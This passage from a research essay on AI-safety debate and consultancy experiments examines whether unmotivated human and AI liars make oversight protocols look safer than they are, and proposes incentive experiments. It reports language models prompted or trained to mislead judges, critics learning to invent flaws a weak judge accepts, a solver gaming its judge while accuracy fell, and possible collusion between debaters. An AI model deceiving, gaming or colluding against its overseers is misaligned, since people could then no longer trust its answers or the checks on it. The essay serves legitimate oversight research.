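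Practice, hourly pay and a reward for deceiving the judge gave these participants better incentives than most dishonest debaters have had. But the instructions limited which lies they could use. Stuhlmüller said a winning answer had to be one that a reader of the entire article would clearly see as wrong, which ruled out half-truths that careful readers might argue about.

The length of the game probably made the reward less motivating. In an extreme case Ought reports, 22 people worked on a single tree for more than two months and completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions without reaching a verdict. A malicious expert who polished one answer in that tree gained nothing by it. Even in a tree that finished, the result depended on many other people's work, so a reward for the final verdict would not have been very salient. To get more trees to finish, Ought had the two experts agree to pursue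 one branch and concede the rest.

Ought concluded that rules, feedback and a game to win were not enough for good strategies to emerge by themselves, though it had expected they would be. Participants found tactics that suited the quirks of this game, and inventing better ones took concentrated work by a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic. This conclusion was mainly about strategies for questioning experts, but learning to lie well through a tree of subquestions in spare hours is probably no easier. Like the participants in Camerer and Hogarth's review who lacked the right knowledge, the malicious experts may have needed more knowledge as well as an incentive.

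Ought's participants seem to have enjoyed themselves, and Ought thanked them for including jokes in their malicious answers. The jokes suggest a motive of the kind Smith called game value, though a person intent on fooling the judge would probably have left them out.

By late 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. Weak lying by the malicious experts can't explain this, since it would have made the method look better. Ought then decided to have its employees devise the strategies and test them on smaller trees, and the film-review experiment followed. This replaced malicious experts, who had some reward for winning, with employees, for whom Ought reported none.

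### Experiments with nobody to deceive

Ought's first human experiments had no liars. Ought (2018) describes seven one-hour sessions in which 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations worked together, mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece of a question. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one or two hours this way, so the group finished only a few.

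In a second set of experiments, programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles. Each had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to the next person. According to Ought, 98 people signed up, made 281 attempts at 40 problems, and solved four of the problems. On one problem, a chain of 41 people failed to remove a mistake in a single line of code.

Ought reported no payment for either set, but this matters less than it does for the film reviews. Everyone was trying to find the right answer, so nobody had to adopt a goal that went against their habits. If some volunteers didn't try very hard, decomposition would look less useful than it is. The time limits may have done more harm than any lack of motivation. Ought thought the 90-second limit made people frantic, and preferred to limit how much participants could read and write instead.

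### After the film reviews

Ought ended its experiments on judging arguments in pieces and turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant. In 2022, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts online as jungofthewon, was asked whether anyone was still studying factored cognition. They weren't sure about anyone outside Elicit, but said new researchers were reportedly interested. Human experiments on the scale of Ought's seem to have stopped.

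The question these experiments were meant to answer is still open. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that splitting up a research task can leave pieces that experts disagree about, such as how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Decomposition is still useful if people judge each piece more accurately than the whole, but nobody knows how far this holds for alignment research.

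Ought's judges often disagreed about single steps even in arguments about film reviews, which are much simpler. How hard a piece is to judge also depends partly on who wrote it. Measuring how well people judge pieces written by a cooperative colleague reveals little about how well they judge pieces written by someone who gains from their mistakes.

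## What AI debaters show about assigned roles and trained incentives

Researchers can give Ruth's job to a language model in two ways. They can write a prompt telling it to argue that the inspector did not advise closing the bridge, which is an instructed role much like an unpaid person's. Or they can train it by having it argue thousands of times and adjusting it towards whatever persuaded the judge. Comparing the two is easier with models than with people, because a model can argue the same case repeatedly without being paid.

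### Told to lie, and bad at it

Michael and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same job as their human consultants. They described no bonus for the humans, and GPT-4 had only its prompt, but the humans and GPT-4 differed greatly in how successfully they lied.

| Consultant | Judge accuracy when the consultant was honest | Judge accuracy when the consultant was dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| A person | About 88% | 60% |
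| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% |

(The 88% is an estimate from the overall accuracy of 74%, assuming that half of the human consultants were honest.)

Judges did better when GPT-4 was lying than when it was telling the truth. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can infer from a botched lie which side the model must be on, but are left in doubt when an honest consultant argues poorly. They thought GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest might partly explain its weak lies. But GPT-4 also argued poorly for correct answers. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 26% of what it quoted in consultancies was repetition, compared with 2% for people. So its lies were probably weak partly because it was bad at arguing in general.

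In 2024, another New York University project asked people who couldn't program to work out what a short piece of code would produce, while language models argued for the right answer or a wrong one. The models struggled to sustain a false case. One defended its answer by treating the code's behaviour as metaphorical, and another admitted mid-debate that its own answer was implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at lying, so the researchers removed the hints. They also gave the dishonest model a doctored record of the code running, but this didn't help much. They dropped the project after two small pilots, mainly because the models would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. On harder questions, the models made too many mistakes on both sides. The judges had done well in consultancy, but the researchers took this as a sign that the test was invalid,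 because it depended on the models lying persuasively and they had not done so.

Khan and colleagues had similar trouble with models that conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. On exam questions and mathematics problems, rewording the prompt didn't stop this. The researchers recommended using long stories instead, because a debater can usually find a quote to support a plausible wrong answer. They also recommended giving both debaters the same prompt, because a model is more likely to concede if the prompt says that its answer is wrong. Parrish and colleagues had similarly not told their freelancers whether the answer they were defending was wrong.

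Concessions by the dishonest debater raise judge accuracy. If it conceded every time, accuracy would be 100%, but the researchers would have learned nothing about whether the protocol works when a debater defends a lie. Khan and colleagues therefore advised others to improve their debaters based on how often they win when arguing both sides, rather than on judge accuracy.

### Sixteen drafts instead of one

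Khan and colleagues also made models more persuasive without training them, by using best-of-N sampling. In the main experiments, the model wrote 16 drafts of each speech. A second model, which couldn't read the story either, estimated how likely each draft was to win over a judge, and the draft it rated highest went into the debate. It is as if Ruth wrote 16 speeches and tried them all on a friend. Her instructions and her feelings about lying would stay the same, so any improvement would come from choosing among more drafts.

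In consultancy, the longer search helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues think this happened because earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room for improvement on wrong ones.

In debate the result went the other way. Khan and colleagues ranked 20 debaters with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated *d* points above an opponent should win a share

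1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their games. GPT-4 Turbo with 16 drafts had a rating of 141, with plain Claude 2.1 at zero, so it should have won about 69% of debates between them if each argued both sides equally often. As debaters' ratings rose, the advantage of having the correct answer grew, and judges became more accurate. This happened even though drafts for wrong answers varied more in persuasiveness than drafts for right ones, which should have given a liar more to gain from throwing out the bad ones. Perhaps the stories simply contained better quotations for the truth, and stronger debaters were better at finding them.

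The finding may not extend far beyond those stories. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including sets on mathematics, logic and images. Choosing the best of four drafts seemed to make debaters more persuasive but barely changed judge accuracy. Stronger models improved accuracy only slightly.

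Testing judges against a consultant who writes a single draft therefore makes them look safer than they would be against one who writes sixteen. In a debate, a dishonest debater who makes little effort may face an opponent who makes equally little, and the judge can end up better off if both work harder.

### Sides assigned and sides chosen

All these experiments assigned the model an answer. Letting it choose would be closer to the original debate proposal, but a model that chooses will mostly tell the truth. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems. It argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, and every time when they told it which answer was correct. A judge could therefore have scored very well by believing everything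 the model said, without providing any oversight.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed measuring how much a protocol rewards honesty instead. They compare the probability that the judge gives to a model's answer when it argues for the truth with the probability when it argues for a falsehood, and subtract the logarithms. If the judge ends up 80% sure of the true answer in the first case and 60% sure of the false one in the second, the difference is

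ln(0.8) − ln(0.6) ≈ 0.29.

Weak liars are a problem for this measure, as they are for judge accuracy. If a half-hearted lie left the judge only 30% sure, the difference would be 0.98, and the protocol would seem to reward honesty more than three times as strongly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results, like those of earlier debate experiments, assume that a model told to be untruthful reasonably imitates one that really is.

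In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues examined free choice indirectly, by picking out the consultancies and debates in which the assigned answer was the one the model would have given anyway. When a lone consultant argued for its own answer, the judge was about as likely to believe it whether the answer was right or wrong. In debates, where the model faced an opponent, it convinced the judge of a wrong answer much less often, although judges also became a little worse at recognising right answers.

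A model arguing for its own mistake thus seems far more convincing than GPT-4 was when Michael and colleagues told it to defend a wrong answer. The comparison is imperfect because the models and tasks differed, and the questions a model gets wrong are probably those where the wrong answer looks plausible. But *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found a similar effect on questions of opinion, where models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched views they already held.

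Arguments *against* a model's prior views scored higher on quality in side-by-side comparisons, so an argument can apparently look better and still persuade less. That makes it less reassuring that, in Parrish and colleagues' quality ratings, the freelancers' arguments for wrong answers scored nearly as well as those for right ones.

### Newer models need less coaxing

GPT-4's clumsy lies in 2023 are a poor guide to what models do now. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues found that a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already better at steering quiz takers towards false answers than people who could earn a bonus for doing so.

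Carro and colleagues did not train Claude Opus 4.5 to persuade either, but it could mislead a weaker model. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, its accuracy fell from 84.4% before hearing from a consultant to 76.6% afterwards. Human judges' accuracy in consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be chance.

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy could have dropped even if Opus 4.5 argued no better for false claims than for true ones, because a judge who starts out mostly right has more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. A consultant on the wrong side half the time would argue against a correct judge in about 42% of sessions and against a mistaken one in about 8%. If the judge gave way in a little under a quarter of each, its accuracy would fall by the 8 points that Carro and colleagues observed. Still, giving way that often to false arguments contrasts sharply with the code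 project, where the models could hardly keep a false story going.

Carro and colleagues had to require each debater to argue a consistent position, so the models still had some tendency towards the truth. A prompt can now get a model to lie fairly competently, but researchers still have to check that it has done so.

### When the reward contradicts the instructions

Training can change a debater more than prompting or choosing between drafts, because it can produce arguments that the original model would almost never have written. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train debaters through self-play, in which a model practises against copies of itself, with a judge trained on questions with known answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) later found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that model judges answered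 questions about long texts more accurately after the debaters had trained to win. Training consultants to persuade did not improve the judges' accuracy.

Both projects assigned sides, but in two other projects, from 2026, one player proposed its own solution to a mathematics problem and a critic attacked it. Wells and colleagues ran one, with a weaker model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues, who ran the other, reported that the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with unfounded criticism, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

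Wells and colleagues could get better mathematics out of a debate even as one side regularly misled the judge and the judging got worse. Training of this kind rewards a solution for doing better than other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic is so effective that the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. A correct solution still receives three times as much reward on average, so training still favours it.

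Kenton and colleagues kept the judge reliable for longer by limiting the length of the critic's replies. When they trained a solver with no critic, it soon learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, one trick appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from checking the answers directly.

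In early trials, Kenton and colleagues also used a ready-made critic that didn't train alongside the solver, and it was no better than having no critic. This is close to a direct comparison between an instructed opponent and a rewarded one, but they mention it only briefly and give no figures. They also cite Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by selecting among drafts and found that a critic helped but optimising it added little.

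The clearest evidence about instructions comes from Kenton and colleagues, who varied the critic's prompt. They told it either to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, or to make the strongest case against the solution. Under both prompts, the critic was rewarded whenever the judge turned against the solver. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it attacked solutions and quibbled over wording in the same way whichever prompt it had.

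Kenton and colleagues also told the solver and critic to mislead. At first both did this badly. The solver made leaps that its own working didn't support and sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong, while the critic overlooked or accepted blatant errors. After about a fifth of the training, the solver had stopped following the prompt and was solving the problems properly, apparently because that was the easier way to win. But when the judge was weakened, the critic learned to invent errors that the judge accepted, and further training didn't correct this.

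So reward overrode instructions to lie and to be fair when it favoured the opposite behaviour. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, and it improved only slowly. The same model easily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. Knowing the answer and getting a judge to accept it are evidently separate skills, for an honest debater as much as for Ruth.

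### Why a trained model is not a paid person

For AI systems, this is good evidence that assigned roles can understate deception. A prompted model's first attempts at lying are a poor guide to what the same model would do after training, and a worse one if its developers had trained it to be honest.

The case is weaker for people. Michael and colleagues gave people and GPT-4 the same role, and the people deceived judges three times as often, so whatever held GPT-4 back affected them much less. Paying them might have made them lie even better, but GPT-4's failure isn't evidence that it would have.

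A model's reluctance to lie also has a different source from a person's. Developers train a chatbot to be truthful with almost everyone, and a prompt telling it to lie works against that training. It may refuse because of a single word, as Claude 3 Opus did. Ruth has the researchers' permission to mislead, which probably removes most of her reluctance, but they can't remove her scruples entirely to see how well she would lie without them. With models, they can come closer to such a test. Khan and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues in 2024, both suggested using "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to refuse them. Comparing one with an ordinary chatbot would help show how much of a lie's weakness comes from honesty training and how much from lack of skill.

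An unpaid person is more likely to fail by stopping too soon. Models don't have an equivalent failing, because the researchers decide how many drafts they write. The best-of-N results are therefore more relevant to people than the refusals are, since they show what a longer search achieves and a bored contractor is likely to cut the search short. The results suggest that a dishonest human consultant who kept searching would fool more judges, but they don't suggest the same about debate when both sides keep searching.

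Training is also a poor model of a bonus. A bonus offered before Ruth starts gives her a reason to try harder, but no new skills. Training changes the model after each round of attempts, so it gradually acquires new skills. The human equivalent would be closer to what Irving and Askell proposed, months of practice against other debaters in which only the winners stay on. If researchers paid Ruth $6 a win and she lied no better than before, they would learn something about the bonus, but very little about how well a person could learn to lie.

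## How a weakly motivated liar would change the results, and how to test for one

If dishonest debaters tried harder, judges would be right less often, but debate could still beat consultancy. Extra effort by liars would lower accuracy in both, and debate's advantage is the difference between the two accuracies. The next few calculations start from Michael and colleagues' figures and add invented effects of a bonus, so they illustrate how the bias works but don't estimate its size.

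### Consultancy as an average

Consultants are honest half the time. If judges are right with probability *H* when the consultant is honest and *L* when the consultant is dishonest, their overall accuracy is

*C* = (*H* + *L*)/2.

At NYU, *C* was 74%, *L* was 60% and *H* was about 88%. If a bonus for each win had made the dishonest consultants search longer for misleading passages, and judges facing them had been right only 45% of the time, overall accuracy would have been (88 + 45)/2, or 66.5%. A weakly motivated liar therefore makes consultancy look safer than it is, but inflates overall accuracy by only half as much as accuracy against dishonest consultants.

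A lazy honest consultant has the opposite effect, but it can't have been large at NYU. Michael and colleagues estimated that even an ideal judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were arguable or had the wrong answer marked as correct. If honest consultants had brought judges up to that limit, overall accuracy would have risen by only about two points.

The 60% comes from about 48 sessions, half of the 96 consultancies, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 46% and 74%. Chance alone could produce an error about as large as the hypothetical drop to 45%.

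In the quiz experiment, where the dishonest persuaders did have a bonus to earn, people with a human persuader did no better on average than people without one. According to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. People with a human persuader got 78.0% right when the persuader argued for the correct answer and 62.4% when the persuader argued for the incorrect one, which also averages to 70.2%.

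### Two people who may not be trying

Accuracy in debate depends on the effort of both debaters. One simple way to write this, which has the same form as the chess ratings that Khan and colleagues used, is

*D* = *h*/(*h* + *d*),

where *h* is how persuasive the honest debater is and *d* is how persuasive the dishonest one is. Both rise with effort. Only their ratio matters, so we can set *d* to 1, and NYU's 84% then makes *h* equal to 5.25.

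We can put the imaginary bonus for consultants on the same scale. A dishonest consultant has no opponent but must overcome the judge's doubts. If those doubts have a strength of 1.5, the judge resists an unpaid consultant 1.5/2.5, or 60%, of the time. To lower that to 45%, the bonus must make the consultant 1.83 times as persuasive. The table shows what would happen in debate if a bonus made either debater, or both, more persuasive by the same factor.

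| | Dishonest debater has no bonus | Dishonest debater has a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater has no bonus | 84% | 74% |
| Honest debater has a bonus | 91% | 84% |

Ruth's extra effort lowers accuracy by ten points if her opponent's effort stays the same. If he works harder too, the two improvements cancel out.

The honest debaters at NYU probably had room to improve. They failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, or about 11 of 24. If they had used that evidence every time, and the judges had then chosen correctly, accuracy would have been about 92%, close to the maximum the questions allowed. So the published 84% could be too low because honest debaters missed things, or too high because dishonest debaters did, and we have a rough measure of only the honest debaters' errors.

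### Where debate's advantage would vanish

Every debate includes a liar, but only half of consultancies do. If a bonus affects only the liars, overall consultancy accuracy therefore falls by half as much as accuracy against dishonest consultants, and debate's advantage shrinks only if debate accuracy falls by more than that. In our example, accuracy against dishonest consultants falls by 15 points, so debate accuracy can fall by up to 7.5 points without reducing debate's advantage. The table starts from a consultancy accuracy of 66.5% and varies how much debate accuracy falls.

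| Debate accuracy with motivated liars | Share of debates the liars win | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16% | 17.5 points |
| 80% | 20% | 13.5 points |
| 76.5% | 23.5% | 10 points |
| 74% | 26% | 7.5 points |
| 66.5% | 33.5% | None |
| 60% | 40% | Consultancy leads by 6.5 points |

At NYU, debate's advantage over consultancy was ten points. Michael and colleagues understated this advantage if better liars would hardly hurt debate, and overstated it slightly if better liars would lower debate accuracy to 74%. For the advantage to vanish, dishonest debaters would have to win about twice as many debates as they did. In the model, they would have to become 2.6 times as persuasive, while the same bonus made consultants only 1.8 times as persuasive.

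It is hard to say how likely that is. Extra work helps a consultant largely by making them better at hiding the passages that matter. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can undo that with one quotation, which suggests that a bonus would help a debater less than it would help a consultant. But debate judges tend to trust a claim that the opponent can't refute, whereas consultancy judges are suspicious from the start. A debater who spent enough hours to find a lie with no quick refutation might therefore gain a great deal.

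The NYU study offers a little evidence. When GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. When people argued, with much more skill, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. So greater skill on both sides moved debate from two points behind consultancy to ten points ahead. Greater effort on both sides might have a similar effect, but a bonus may not affect both sides equally.

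The point at which debate loses its advantage also depends on how we measure that advantage. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much a protocol rewards honesty. If we apply their idea to the share of sessions won, an honest consultant in our example wins 88% of the time and a dishonest one 55%, a ratio of 1.6. In a debate with 66.5% accuracy, the honest debater wins about twice as often as the dishonest one, although judges are equally accurate under both protocols. By this measure, debate would keep its advantage until its accuracy fell to about 61.5%. Accuracy matters more for getting reliable verdicts, while the ratio probably matters more for training an honest system.

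### The average lie and the best lie

Judge accuracy is an average over the lies participants told, but the case for debate depends on accuracy against the best lie available. Judges can't do better against that lie than they do on average, so an average of 84% is only an upper limit on their accuracy against it.

An average can also hide a serious flaw. If one of the 19 participants at NYU had discovered a lie that always worked, she would have won all of the roughly eight debates in which she was the dishonest debater, instead of one or two. Overall accuracy would have fallen from 84% to about 80%, which a reader would attribute to chance. An AI system that discovered the same lie in training could use it in every debate, and accuracy would drop to zero.

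If a lie beats an honest debater who is doing his best, the oversight method has a flaw, however much the liar was paid. But if unpaid liars fail, it may be because no winning lie exists or because they didn't look hard enough for one.

We can put rough numbers on this. Imagine that we start out thinking it equally likely that a winning lie exists and that it doesn't, and that if it exists, each participant has a 2% chance of finding it. The chance that none of 19 participants would find it is 0.98¹⁹, or 68%. If they all fail, the probability that a winning lie exists should therefore fall only from 50% to

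0.5 × 0.68/(0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5) ≈ 41%.

If half-hearted participants have only a 1% chance each, the chance that at least one of them thinks of the lie falls to 45%. We would learn almost nothing from their failure, however many debates they took part in. The number of people matters more than the number of debates, because someone who hasn't thought of the lie by her third debate may well not think of it by her eighth.

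### What researchers have varied so far

No published oversight experiment seems to have randomly varied what its debaters earn. Parrish and colleagues raised their writers' bonuses between their first and second experiments, but they also changed the writers, the judges and the time limit. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested financial incentives, but only for the people who judged an AI system's answers.

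*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* points out that unmotivated human persuaders could make the AI look more impressive than it is, which is a good reason to pay them. It describes its paid persuaders as a motivated, effortful standard of comparison, but they wrote an average of only 14 words per question, compared with 70 for Claude. When a quiz taker asked one of them how confident he was, he replied only "very". The bonus may have doubled the amount they wrote, or it may have had no effect.

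The nearest thing to a direct test is Boudreau and McCubbins' experiment with jurors and paid experts. Each expert gained or lost 50 cents per juror, usually $5.50 if all 11 jurors gave the same answer. A $15 fine for lying raised the chance that an expert would tell the truth by an estimated 44 percentage points. A $1 fine raised it by 41 points, although an expert who fooled all 11 jurors would still have gained $4.50 after paying it. The experts may have treated the fine as a sign that lying was wrong, or at least unwelcome, as well as a cost. Ruth could similarly take a bonus for deceiving the judge as a sign that the researchers really want her to succeed.

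In other sessions, the two experts exchanged reasons in up to three rounds and the jurors read the transcript, which comes close to a debate with a paid liar. The experts who profited from the jurors' mistakes lied every time, so the jurors could not benefit from any reluctance to lie. Even so, their chance of a correct answer was an estimated 44 percentage points higher than that of people who worked alone. This is encouraging for debate, but a good reason often lets jurors check a mathematics problem themselves. The experts could also pick their reasons, true or false, from a prepared list, so lying took little effort or skill. Boudreau and McCubbins had no group of experts who were only told to lie, so the experiment can't show what the money added.

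### Paying one side at a time

A direct test would vary debaters' incentives to win while keeping the questions and judges the same. The researchers would recruit everyone on the same terms, pay the same hourly wage for preparation up to a fixed number of hours, and then assign people to groups at random. In consultancy, one group would have only the instruction to win, another would compete on a leaderboard that counts wins, and a third would earn a bonus for each win. Honest and dishonest consultants in the same group would have the same incentives, and the researchers would report judge accuracy separately for each role.

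A debate experiment needs four groups, one for each cell of the earlier table of bonuses. If researchers compared only debates where both debaters were paid with debates where neither was, they might find 84% accuracy in each. They would conclude that money makes no difference, even if it had made both sides much more persuasive. If they also pay only the honest debater in some debates and only the dishonest one in others, they can measure each bonus's effect separately.

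Paying only one side could encourage the debaters to collude. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studies debates between language models of different strengths, assumes that both debaters really compete, but acknowledges that advanced systems might instead work together to deceive the judge. People could do the same for money. If Ruth earns $6 for a win and her opponent earns nothing either way, he loses nothing by withholding the rest of the inspector's sentence, and they can split the $6 afterwards. Michael and colleagues made such deals harder by hiding participants' identities from one another until each session was over. They also asked participants to guess who else had taken part, which helps to check whether the precaution worked.

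The judges should not know which group a debater belongs to. Each judge should see sessions from every group, because some judges are much better than others, and if one group happened to get the better judges, its liars would look worse than they were. At NYU, the top two judges together judged 36 human debates and were right in all of them, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found in a courtroom-style experiment that competing testimony alone did not bring unsophisticated jurors up to the level of sophisticated ones.

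All the groups should also run at the same time. Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June, so the participants in debate and consultancy differed somewhat, and they had more experience by the time they became consultants.

Besides judge accuracy, the researchers should measure how long each debater spends preparing and how much evidence the judge never sees. To measure the unseen evidence, people who know the story could list the decisive passages before anyone argues about it. Afterwards, they would count how many of those passages reached the judge and note whether a dishonest consultant had denied that any existed. In debates, the count would also show how much the honest debater had overlooked. In the NYU study, debaters rated from 1 to 5 how effectively each side had used the available evidence, but those ratings can't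 account for passages the debaters never noticed.

Together, these measures would help explain a result. If liars with a bonus spend longer preparing but don't deceive more judges, they probably lack skill, like the students in Nairobi who worked longer for large bonuses without doing much better. If they spend no longer preparing but withhold more and deceive more judges, the money probably made them willing to use tricks they already knew. If nothing changes, they may already have been trying as hard as they could, or the bonus may have been too small to matter. Testing two bonus sizes would help separate those explanations and guard against the possibility that a small payment is worse than none.

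### How many sessions it would take

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in accuracy against dishonest consultants from 60% to 50%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of sessions needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.6 and 0.5, this comes to about 385, and a slightly more exact version of the formula gives 388. The size of the difference has a large influence, because the formula divides by its square.

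| Difference to detect | Sessions needed per group |
|---|---|
| Dishonest consultancy, 60% to 45% | About 170 |
| Dishonest consultancy, 60% to 50% | About 390 |
| Dishonest consultancy, 60% to 55% | About 1,530 |
| Debate, 84% to 74% | About 260 |
| Change in debate's advantage, 10 to 17.5 points | About 900, in each of four groups |

The NYU study had about 48 dishonest consultancies. Even with 48 in each of two groups, researchers could have reliably detected only a very large effect, such as a fall from 60% to about 33%.

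With three groups of 390, the researchers would need 1,170 dishonest consultancies and as many honest ones, so that judges don't learn to expect a liar. The total of 2,340 sessions is nearly six times the 413 that Michael and colleagues collected in about seven months. If each session took two hours of a consultant's time and one of a judge's, at $20 an hour, wages would come to about $140,000. Bonuses of $6 a win for one of the three groups would add only about $3,000.

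These figures assume that every session is independent, which is not true when the same people argue repeatedly. A gifted liar may win most of her sessions, and if she happens to be in the bonus group, the bonus will get the credit. When each person takes part in *m* sessions, and the results of two sessions with the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, the researchers have to multiply the number of sessions by

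1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 15 sessions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.4, so each group needs about 940 sessions instead of 390. Using the same judges repeatedly causes a similar problem. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, the gap between debate and consultancy was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.0487).

The simplest remedy is to use more people. Carro and colleagues had each person judge a single debate, which also stopped one debate from influencing how someone judged the next. This is harder with debaters, who have to read a long story and benefit from practice. Each debater could instead argue with a bonus in some weeks and without one in others, so that gifted liars appear equally often in both conditions. But if Ruth discovers a trick while earning $6 a win, she can still use it after the bonus ends, and she may resent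 losing the money. Both would distort the comparison.

A small, inexpensive trial could show whether the large experiment is worth running. Preparation time and withheld evidence are easier to study than verdicts, because they depend less on the judge and provide more information per session than a right-or-wrong verdict. About 63 people in each of two groups would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in preparation time. If a bonus changed neither how long people prepared nor what they withheld, it would be unlikely to have much effect on judges. In its agenda, AISI asks for small trials like this to improve the design of later human experiments.

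### A prize for the best lie

The experiment would measure how much a bonus changes the average, but it would be an inefficient way to look for a lie that defeats the protocol, because in most of the 2,340 sessions people would tell ordinary lies or the truth. Researchers who want the best lie could instead announce a prize for it, as Barnes and colleagues considered doing at OpenAI.

For example, they might offer $5,000 to the person who wins the most debates from the dishonest side. This would give Ruth more reason to take risks. If she got a bonus for each win, she would gain by improving a lie that works 30% of the time so that it works 35% of the time. That improvement is almost worthless when only the top scorer wins a prize, because somebody else will probably do better than 35%. She should instead spend her time on a strange idea that will probably fail but might work every time.

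A prize would also attract skilled liars, which would make the search more effective. If 100 people entered, each with the 2% chance of finding a winning lie that we assumed earlier, there would be an 87% chance that at least one found it. If they all failed, the probability that such a lie exists would fall from 50% to about 12%, compared with 41% after 19 people had failed.

This depends on the entrants making a real effort. More entrants mean more ideas, but a prize then gives each person less reason to work hard. With 100 equally able entrants, each wins $50 on average, which pays for little more than three hours at $15 an hour. Researchers could pay the most promising entrants for their time after a first round, so that the prize mainly has to motivate them to look for something clever.

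The researchers would also have to avoid rewarding luck. At NYU, dishonest debaters won 16% of their debates with ordinary lies. If 100 people with the same chance of winning each took part in five debates, about three people would win at least three debates. The researchers should ask the leading entrants to repeat their success in, say, 20 new debates with unfamiliar questions, judges and opponents. Someone who told only ordinary lies would have less than one chance in 1,000 of winning at least ten of them.

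The honest debaters in these contests need a strong incentive too. If they make little effort, a mediocre lie could win the prize, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the protocol was flawed. The researchers could publish the winning lie and offer a second prize for the best reply. If someone finds a reply that other honest debaters can learn, the protocol may be sound and the lie may have won because it was unfamiliar. If nobody does, the researchers should change the rules and start again, as the OpenAI group did when it introduced cross-examination.

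Researchers can't use a prize to estimate how far off the published accuracy figures are, because they wouldn't know how the winners compare with ordinary participants or how many ideas each person tried and abandoned. Only the random experiment can measure that. But if money is short, it makes sense to offer the prize first. It might uncover, for $5,000, a lie that defeats the protocol, and there would then be little point in spending $140,000 to measure how the protocol performs against average liars.
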